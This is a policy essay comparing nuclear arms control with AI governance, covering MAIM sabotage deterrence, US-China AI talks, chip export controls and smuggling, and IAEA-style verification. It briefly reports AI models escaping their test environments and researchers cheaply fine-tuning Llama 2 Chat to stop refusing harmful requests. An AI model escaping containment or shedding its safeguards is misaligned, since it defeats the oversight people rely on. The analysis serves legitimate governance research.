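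Deterrence requires weapons that can survive a first strike. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 950 of them. The remaining 50 can still destroy 50 cities, so no sane enemy would attack. If the attack would destroy all 1,000, the missiles deter nobody, and they make a crisis more dangerous because their owner has to fire them early or lose them. Submarines, which are hard for an enemy to find, solved most of this problem. Missile defences can bring it back, because an attacker that can shoot down the last 50 missiles is in the same position as if it had destroyed them on the ground.

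In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend most of their territory against missiles. Each preferred to remain vulnerable as long as the other did too, because every new defence would have led the other side to build more missiles. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union could accept a freeze because it had caught up, and the United States could because it had stopped adding launchers and wanted the Soviets to stop as well.

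The 1972 agreements did not restrict putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target, a technique in which the Americans were ahead. A ban would have ended their lead, so they did not press for one on terms the Soviets could accept. The lead lasted about five years before the Soviets mastered the technique, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads under agreements meant to restrain them. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about what would happen when both sides had the technique. For AI, this may be the most useful episode in the history of the nuclear arms race, because it shows what can happen when a leader exempts its strongest technology from limits.

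Reductions came later, after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

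No binding limit has replaced it. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) reports that Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement," days before the expiry, and that he wants China to join. China has little reason to. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal ceiling would require the United States and Russia to scrap most of their weapons or allow China to expand its arsenal about eightfold.

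On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's own statement omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may mean its position is shifting. However, Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still holds to the demand, and Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons. All three countries are also upgrading their arsenals (Kimball, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026). Earlier nuclear limits lasted while two roughly equal powers wanted them, but nobody has yet found terms that suit three powers with unequal arsenals.

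### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

If AI rivals can't agree on limits, they might still restrain each other by threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that a form of deterrence was already emerging, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the argument that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Knowing this, neither side would make the attempt.

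The threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the three set out the idea, escalate from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the power supply to the list of targets. A state might threaten sabotage without carrying it out, and its rival might hold back to avoid provoking it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like this may happen by default, and cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's.

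Mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, threatens a much smaller loss than mutual assured destruction. A state whose bid failed would lose some buildings and some time, rather than its cities. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the state that tries, that failure means a loss of *C*, and that a rival has a probability *d* of noticing and stopping the attempt. The attempt is worth making whenever 100(1 − *d*) is greater than *dC*. If failure means national destruction, with *C* at 10,000, a 1 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter the state. If it means a lost data centre and a year's delay, with *C* at 10, the rival has to be able to stop more than 90 per cent of attempts. Sabotage is therefore a deterrent only if the rival can very reliably see the project, know when to act and stop it.

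AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to follow one another's progress than supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) admit. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines, but they can't show what the chips are computing or whether a researcher has found a better method. In 1960, American intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet missiles many times over, even though missiles are large and stand in fixed places. In 1943, the Allies sabotaged the supply of heavy water to German physicists, a year after Germany had decided against a crash programme for a bomb. A similar mistake with AI would mean attacking a rival that was not making a bid for AI dominance.

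The threshold for a strike is also unclear. A nuclear attack is unmistakable once it begins, whereas an attempt at superintelligence may look like ordinary product development until very late. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, criticises the proposal because nobody could define or monitor its red lines. One possible threshold is the point that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors, when AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival would have to either attack what still looks like a normal industry or wait for certainty and risk acting too late.

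Even a successful attack might not achieve much. MIRI doubts that sabotage would deny a rival the technology, and Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The project's staff would keep their knowledge, and copies of the weights would probably exist elsewhere. Past attacks on nuclear programmes give these doubts some support. The cyberattack on Iran wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret programme that foreign governments did not fully uncover until after the 1991 Gulf War.

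*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but it raises a further problem with deterrence. If AI companies made their systems very secure against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. So protecting model weights from thieves also weakens the mild forms of deterrence and leaves the violent ones. Missile defence created a similar paradox for nuclear deterrence, which the superpowers resolved by treaty.

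Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, and that the right measures can make it stabilising. The original proposal included an agreed ladder of escalation, data centres built far from cities, and some openness about what happens inside them. This is a good answer to critics who object to the threats themselves, since a frightened government may well make them, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter rivals. Rivals would also have to negotiate most of the stabilising measures, so MAIM can't replace an agreement, though it may give both sides a reason to want one.

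### How much credit the nuclear order deserves

Advocates of AI agreements tend to assume that the nuclear ones succeeded. Panda and LaRoche disputed this in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised in Romanian. They think people who draw the comparison credit nuclear treaties with results that had other causes.

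Their evidence is a list of countries that might have had the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes after the United States offered protection and trade and threatened to withdraw military support. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Libya gave in to long American and British pressure. Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and got it. Even China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, stayed out of the NPT until 1992.

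Panda and LaRoche also argue that luck deserves much of the credit people give deterrence and hotlines for avoiding nuclear war. During the Cuban crisis, American officers planned an invasion without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviets already had on the island. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. In a paper on international security, OpenAI identifies the early Cold War as the closest parallel to AI and also attributes its outcome partly to "a great degree of luck".

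If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 92 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is consistent with either level of risk, so it can't show that the system was safe.

Panda and LaRoche's account of proliferation is less convincing, because it treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressure from powerful states as rival explanations. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty can't be credited with the whole difference, because Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. But the treaty did make pressure easier to apply. South Korea ratified it in 1975 at American urging, and after that a secret programme would have broken a promise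 that inspectors were there to check. Sweden could safely save the money a weapons programme would have cost partly because its neighbours had made the same promise. Of the four countries that Panda and LaRoche name as having defied the system, three never joined the treaty, and only North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb. Some of that record reflects the tendency of states that want the bomb not to sign, and Iraq and Libya did sign but cheated. The limits probably slowed proliferation because powerful states were willing to enforce them.

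On that reading, some AI agreements look more achievable than others. If the United States and China agreed to keep a dangerous kind of AI from spreading, they could put similar pressure on other countries, many of which depend on one or the other for chips, trade or defence. No country has that kind of leverage over the United States or China. They resemble the superpowers of 1970, which limited their own weapons only when it suited both.

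Panda and LaRoche count private ownership of AI as another obstacle, because companies move faster than governments and have strong commercial reasons to continue. But private ownership may make AI easier to limit than nuclear weapons, because a government has authority over companies within its borders that it lacks over a foreign state building bombs. It can order a company to stop training a model, though it may not want to.

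### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. A meeting of their delegations in Switzerland the next year went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The Soviets reacted in much the same way to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

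In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The Trump administration then let the talks lapse. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. As late as May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

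Four months later, in September, the two sides held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue". The difference seems to be a matter of taste, but neither government has yet said what either term covers.

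The channel was equally undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. For the channel to work, he said, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count. In 1963 the superpowers had their hotline running ten weeks after signing the agreement. In November 2026, eight weeks after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still listing a direct channel among the aims of the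 next talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Those talks took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's official news agency, which reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Without a published text, it is hard to know whether China agreed to Bessent's version. The meeting produced warm words and a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced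 chips, and China's government objected.

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of decisions that military leaders don't want to hand over anyway. This puts them about where the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1963, but without a working hotline. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks their relations may not allow much more. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Nuclear history suggests that limits are hard to agree on in this situation, because the leader doesn't want to give up its lead and the follower doesn't want to make that lead permanent.

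A government can also promise a rival only what it can make its own companies do. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may improve how the six companies behave, but a Chinese negotiator could not rely on it, since any company could drop out at any time.

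### What a ban on superintelligence would have to offer

Some campaigners want to go much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had proposed an international halt to large training runs in 2023. MIRI quotes him as saying that, to enforce the halt, signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MAIM relies on the same kind of threat, but under Yudkowsky's proposal a treaty would define when it applies.

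Other proposals are closer to the NPT. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would let only countries with adequate domestic regulation have powerful chips. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AI and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Both proposals would need to offer something to the countries left outside. The NPT offered non-nuclear states reactors and a promise of disarmament, and the obvious equivalent is access to the benefits of AI without the ability to train the strongest models. Excluded countries may want a firmer commitment this time, because the nuclear powers have kept their weapons for more than fifty years despite that promise.

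Between the leaders, a ban on superintelligence has one advantage over the missile treaties: because nobody has superintelligence yet, neither side would have to destroy anything or admit to being behind. The superpowers agreed to similar bans on nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and on the seabed in 1971, but they gave up little, since neither had much military use for such weapons. Superintelligence is closer to the multiple warheads of 1972, because the leader expects a great deal from it.

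A shared belief that superintelligence would endanger its own builder would change this, since the temptation to race depends on how each side judges that risk. In 2024 the Chinese delegation considered the idea academic. Two years later Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, a statement that committed him to nothing but at least addressed the right subject. If both governments came to believe in the danger, they would still need a way to check on each other, and the dispute over what comes first would return. An agreement in small steps, with each side giving up a little and checking before it gives up more, would avoid the mistake that Baruch and Gromyko both made.

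### Whether it takes a disaster

Panda and LaRoche observe that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, an event that turned fear into political action. Several companies' models have escaped their test environments, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have done no large-scale harm. Panda and LaRoche doubt that such incidents can sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight, though they also say it would be too dangerous to wait for a worse one.

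The nuclear record gives less support to the idea that disaster brings agreement than people often suppose. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which failed within months. It also led to Stalin's successful crash programme to build a bomb, because seeing what a weapon can do makes governments want it as well as making people afraid of it. The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without war, and years of public worry about fallout. Fear of further proliferation helped to produce the NPT, and the treaties of 1972 depended on parity between the superpowers. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 without a disaster to prompt them.

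AI diplomacy has so far followed the pattern of 1963. Alarm over Mythos brought Washington and Beijing back to talks within weeks, although the model had caused no catastrophe. A worse scare might lead them to build the incident channel. It would be less likely to produce limits on development unless both governments concluded that the technology itself was the danger. If they blamed each other, as they might after a cyberattack that neither could trace with confidence, it could speed up the race.

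## Nuclear material and AI chips as points of control

Limits between rivals have to apply to something that outsiders can count or withhold. For nuclear weapons, that is fissile material. Many proposals for AI would control the advanced chips used to train frontier models, an approach called compute governance.

### Why the bomb depends on its material

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls the shortage of fissile material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project spent far more on making this material than on designing the bombs. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and the plutonium, received 84 per cent of that, and Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, received 4 per cent.

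Physics largely sets the amount of nuclear material a bomb needs. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the chain reaction to continue. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is called the critical mass. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives it as 48 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and 10 kilograms for plutonium-239. A shell that reflects neutrons back into the metal roughly halves the critical mass, and compressing the metal to twice its normal density would cut it to a quarter. The IAEA's own threshold, which it calls a significant quantity, is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

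In 2024 the world held about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for more than 100,000 bombs by the IAEA's figures for the amount needed per bomb. But only 20 countries hold a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material, half as many as in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Inspectors can find plutonium by its radiation, but highly enriched uranium is a weak source. At the surface of a few kilograms of metal, the gamma radiation from weapons-grade uranium is about 600 times weaker than from weapons-grade plutonium, and the National Research Council considers it a negligible obstacle to a thief. Uranium production is easier to find than the metal itself. Mining and milling enough uranium for a weapons programme is a large and distinctive operation. The gaseous diffusion plants that enriched uranium for the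 early American arsenal were huge and used immense amounts of electricity. Centrifuge plants need 20 to 30 times less power and can be much smaller, so they are easier to hide.

### How chips compare

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest input to AI for governments to control. The other technical inputs, data and algorithms, are information, which anyone can copy once it is public. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Officials can also count chips and look up how fast they run. Frontier training requires thousands of chips in one place, with a power supply and cooling equipment that are usually visible in satellite images.

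Sastry and colleagues note in an appendix on the comparison that, strictly, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium. The chip does the processing, the data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant, and the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium. A nuclear regime that monitored every centrifuge but let enriched uranium circulate freely would be useless, and a regime that controls chips but not the trained model's weights has the same gap.

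The appendix also lists ways the comparison fails. Inspectors can match uranium's emissions to its composition, but they can't do this with chips, which give off no radiation. Elsewhere, Sastry and colleagues write that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A capable model also has far more uses than enriched uranium. Nuclear controls took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises.

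Chips have one clear advantage over uranium as a point of control, because so few companies can make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American company Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the processors in AI data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. By comparison, each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Advanced AI chips are also easy to separate from the rest of the electronics trade, since they made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A government could restrict them without affecting phones or laptops.

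### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an international bargain based on this supply chain. He says the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the chain's value. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers to a common safety standard and share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also deny chips and large-scale cloud computing to non-members that might undercut the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the bargain resembles the central one in the NPT.

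A member that received chips and weights could leave the agreement and keep them, a danger O'Keefe recognises. Something similar happened with nuclear aid. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Selling access to a model that runs on the supplier's own computers would avoid this problem because the supplier could cut off access, but a government might not want to depend on it for the same reason. Hatz reports another objection, that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries, as critics say the nuclear order has done.

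The plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe takes neither for granted, because a government that sees AI as vital to its security may regulate its national champions leniently or build its own systems. He also concedes that nobody yet knows how to monitor compliance at an acceptable cost.

### The same model on fewer chips

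Suppose governments want to control who can train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. Training it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. This assumes the chips do useful work at 40 per cent of their capacity, so that each completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in those 7.8 million seconds.

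Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same performance from less computing. The table shows how many chips would be needed to train an equally capable model in later years if chips got no faster.

| Years later | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
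| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

The project also becomes harder to detect because it uses less power. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 32,000 of them need about 45 megawatts. A group of 900 needs just over 1 megawatt, which a large commercial building might use.

Both rates are uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Going from 32,000 chips to 1,000 takes five halvings, so on their figures a developer with 1,000 chips might have to wait two to six years. The sixfold rate is just above their range, but their estimate covers only the main stage of training, and better methods for the later stages may have raised the true rate. However,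 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most at large scale. If so, a developer with few chips gains less from it than the table suggests.

The amount of material needed for a bomb hasn't fallen in this way. Advanced weapons programmes can use as little as 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports, compared with the 8 kilograms the IAEA assumes for a first bomb. That saves a little over half, and designers can't repeat the saving every year. Nuclear controls have weakened on equipment rather than material. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and Pakistani enrichment technology reached North Korea and Iran. But these changes took decades, and centrifuges remain very hard to build.

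Chips still matter as the number needed to train a given model falls, because the leading developer can use the better algorithms too. If its computing power quadruples and its algorithms become three times as efficient every year, its effective computing power is 144 times greater after two years. By then, a rival with 3,600 chips can train only the model that the leader had at the start. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls can influence who works at the frontier but only delay the spread of any fixed level of ability. That delay is useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of another government, but it does much less against a terrorist group, which needs only a model that is good enough.

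Some dangerous models might not need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a number that about 32 of the example's chips could perform in 90 days. The 2023 executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computing. They accept that better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit obsolete, and suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years. About 320 chips could do that much computing in 90 days,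 so the authorities would then be licensing universities and small companies. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt small-scale computing, because monitoring it would threaten privacy and concentrate power. Governments could keep lowering the limit and still exempt small-scale computing for a few years, but not indefinitely.

### Copying and releasing weights

Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, so the owner's records may show the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to model weights. Information about bomb design has spread without giving everyone a bomb, whereas someone who has a model's weights needs only enough hardware to run it.

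Developers also publish weights on purpose, so that anyone can use and adapt them. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once others have downloaded them. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, can be diluted until it is no longer usable in weapons. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of it from its weapons programme into reactor fuel, which the United States bought. Removing a published model's safeguards can also be very cheap. Researchers with $200 and a single chip trained Meta's Llama 2 Chat to stop refusing most harmful requests.

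Publishing model weights weakens chip controls most when open-weight models are close behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the lag at about a year, but it used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk that much. The comparison also relies on benchmarks, which can overstate the ability of a model tuned to do well on them.

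Even a lag of a year would undermine controls meant to stop others from gaining an ability. A group that could never assemble 32,000 chips can download a model that somebody else trained. But a government that wants to run millions of copies at once still needs large data centres, so chip controls limit how widely an actor can use a published model even when they can't prevent its use.

### American export controls as a test

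American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a real-world test of compute governance. They differ from Chips for Peace in that the United States imposed them on a rival and offered nothing in return. The United States has also changed them so often that their effects are hard to isolate.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide rule on AI chip exports (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies, kept the existing ban on exports to countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, and put most other countries in a middle group. The rule also covered the storage of the most advanced models' weights, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

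The Trump administration's policy on selling AI chips to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent, and the Commerce Department set conditions the following month. Meanwhile Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips, to help its own manufacturers. Washington has treated chips partly as a security risk and partly as something to trade, whereas it is hard to imagine a government licensing plutonium sales to a rival for a share of the price.

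Smugglers have also moved large numbers of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the three used dummy machines to deceive auditors.

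Nuclear controls would fail with losses on this scale, since 25 kilograms of uranium may be enough for a bomb. Chip controls can still work with more leakage, because a few thousand chips scattered among many buyers are too few for any of them to do a frontier training run. At about $30,000 per chip, the December case would involve about 5,000 chips, a small share of what a leading developer uses. But a single buyer with all of them would have more than enough for the run in the example after two years of threefold progress.

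The Chinese company DeepSeek provides evidence for both sides of the argument. In December 2024 it published the weights of a model called V3, which it said it had trained in under two months on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to satisfy the 2022 rules. The training run took about 3 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25, yet V3 outperformed it on many tests. So the controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a strong model and giving it away. But the United States allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023, so the case is weak evidence about tighter rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

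AI Frontiers draws the pessimistic conclusion that export controls can delay competitors but cannot permanently keep the technology from them. An export cartel works only while its members control something that nobody else can get, and restrictions give everyone outside it a reason to find substitutes. If open-weight models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less need for large stocks of restricted chips.

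Supporters of compute governance can accept most of this and still favour controls. Sastry and colleagues expect hardware and software progress to make the controls less effective, and want society to use the time before then to build defences against the models that will later run on uncontrolled chips. The record since 2022 offers some evidence that controls slow a rival at the frontier, though it can't show by how much. There is almost no evidence in it that controls on chips alone will keep a capability from spreading after someone has published a model that has it.

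Using the controls may also make them stop working sooner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. If China succeeds in making advanced chips in quantity, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to decide alone who gets them, and any bargain based on the chip supply will have to include China as a supplier.

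## Inspecting nuclear weapons, failing to inspect biological ones, and verifying AI

A government that agrees to limit its AI development will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors have checked compliance with nuclear agreements for more than sixty years, with a good record overall but some serious failures. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale soon after signing. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements borrow from nuclear inspections, although some of the difficulties are closer to those of verifying limits on biological weapons.

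In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) point out that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of checking. The IAEA works inside a state to confirm that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states, each checking whether the other is keeping to the limits they negotiated. The Stimson Center gives the motto of American-Soviet arms control as "trust but verify", and the international inspectors' motto as "never trust, just verify".

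### How the IAEA checks a civilian programme

Under safeguards, a state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must first declare to the IAEA where it keeps nuclear material and how much it has, apart from material in mines, mills and certain waste sites. The operators of its nuclear plants record the stock in each area and everything that moves in or out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that even a false declaration helps inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

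Inspectors then compare the accounts with what is in the building. They count containers, weigh them, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They measure many containers roughly to catch someone who has emptied a few, and a random selection precisely to catch someone who has taken a little from each. They close some containers with seals that reveal tampering and leave cameras running over others. If a seal is unbroken, they can rely on the figure from their last visit. They also check the building against its floor plans, in case it has a room the state did not mention. Inspectors usually return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb.

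If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats its measurements and may request wider access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate, without proving that the state is building a weapon. But it can't force its way in or impose serious penalties. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer check a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

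### What accounting can miss

Accounting works best on sealed items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods. It is less exact in a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, where the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid and some of it sticks to the equipment. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, a measurement error of 1 per cent means the records will typically be off by about 80 kilograms, even if nobody steals anything.

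Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they must ignore any apparent loss below 1.645 times the uncertainty, or 132 kilograms. But a theft of exactly 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because random error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least twice that size. That is 264 kilograms, or about 3.3 times the uncertainty, and equals 33 of the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantities. Some critics think a bomb needs much less than 8 kilograms, in which case 264 kilograms would be enough for more than 33 bombs.

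Balancing the accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 667 kilograms in a month, so the same calculation gives a detectable loss of 22 kilograms. Monthly accounting helps less against a slow theft, because a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month and the errors add up. Inspectors therefore depend on seals and cameras to catch what the accounts miss. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these safeguards.

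Chips are easier to count than plutonium, since each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. The uncertainty comes from chips that nobody has listed. If the world had 10 million top AI chips and 1 per cent went uncounted, those 100,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. The same run would take 32,000 chips 90 days.

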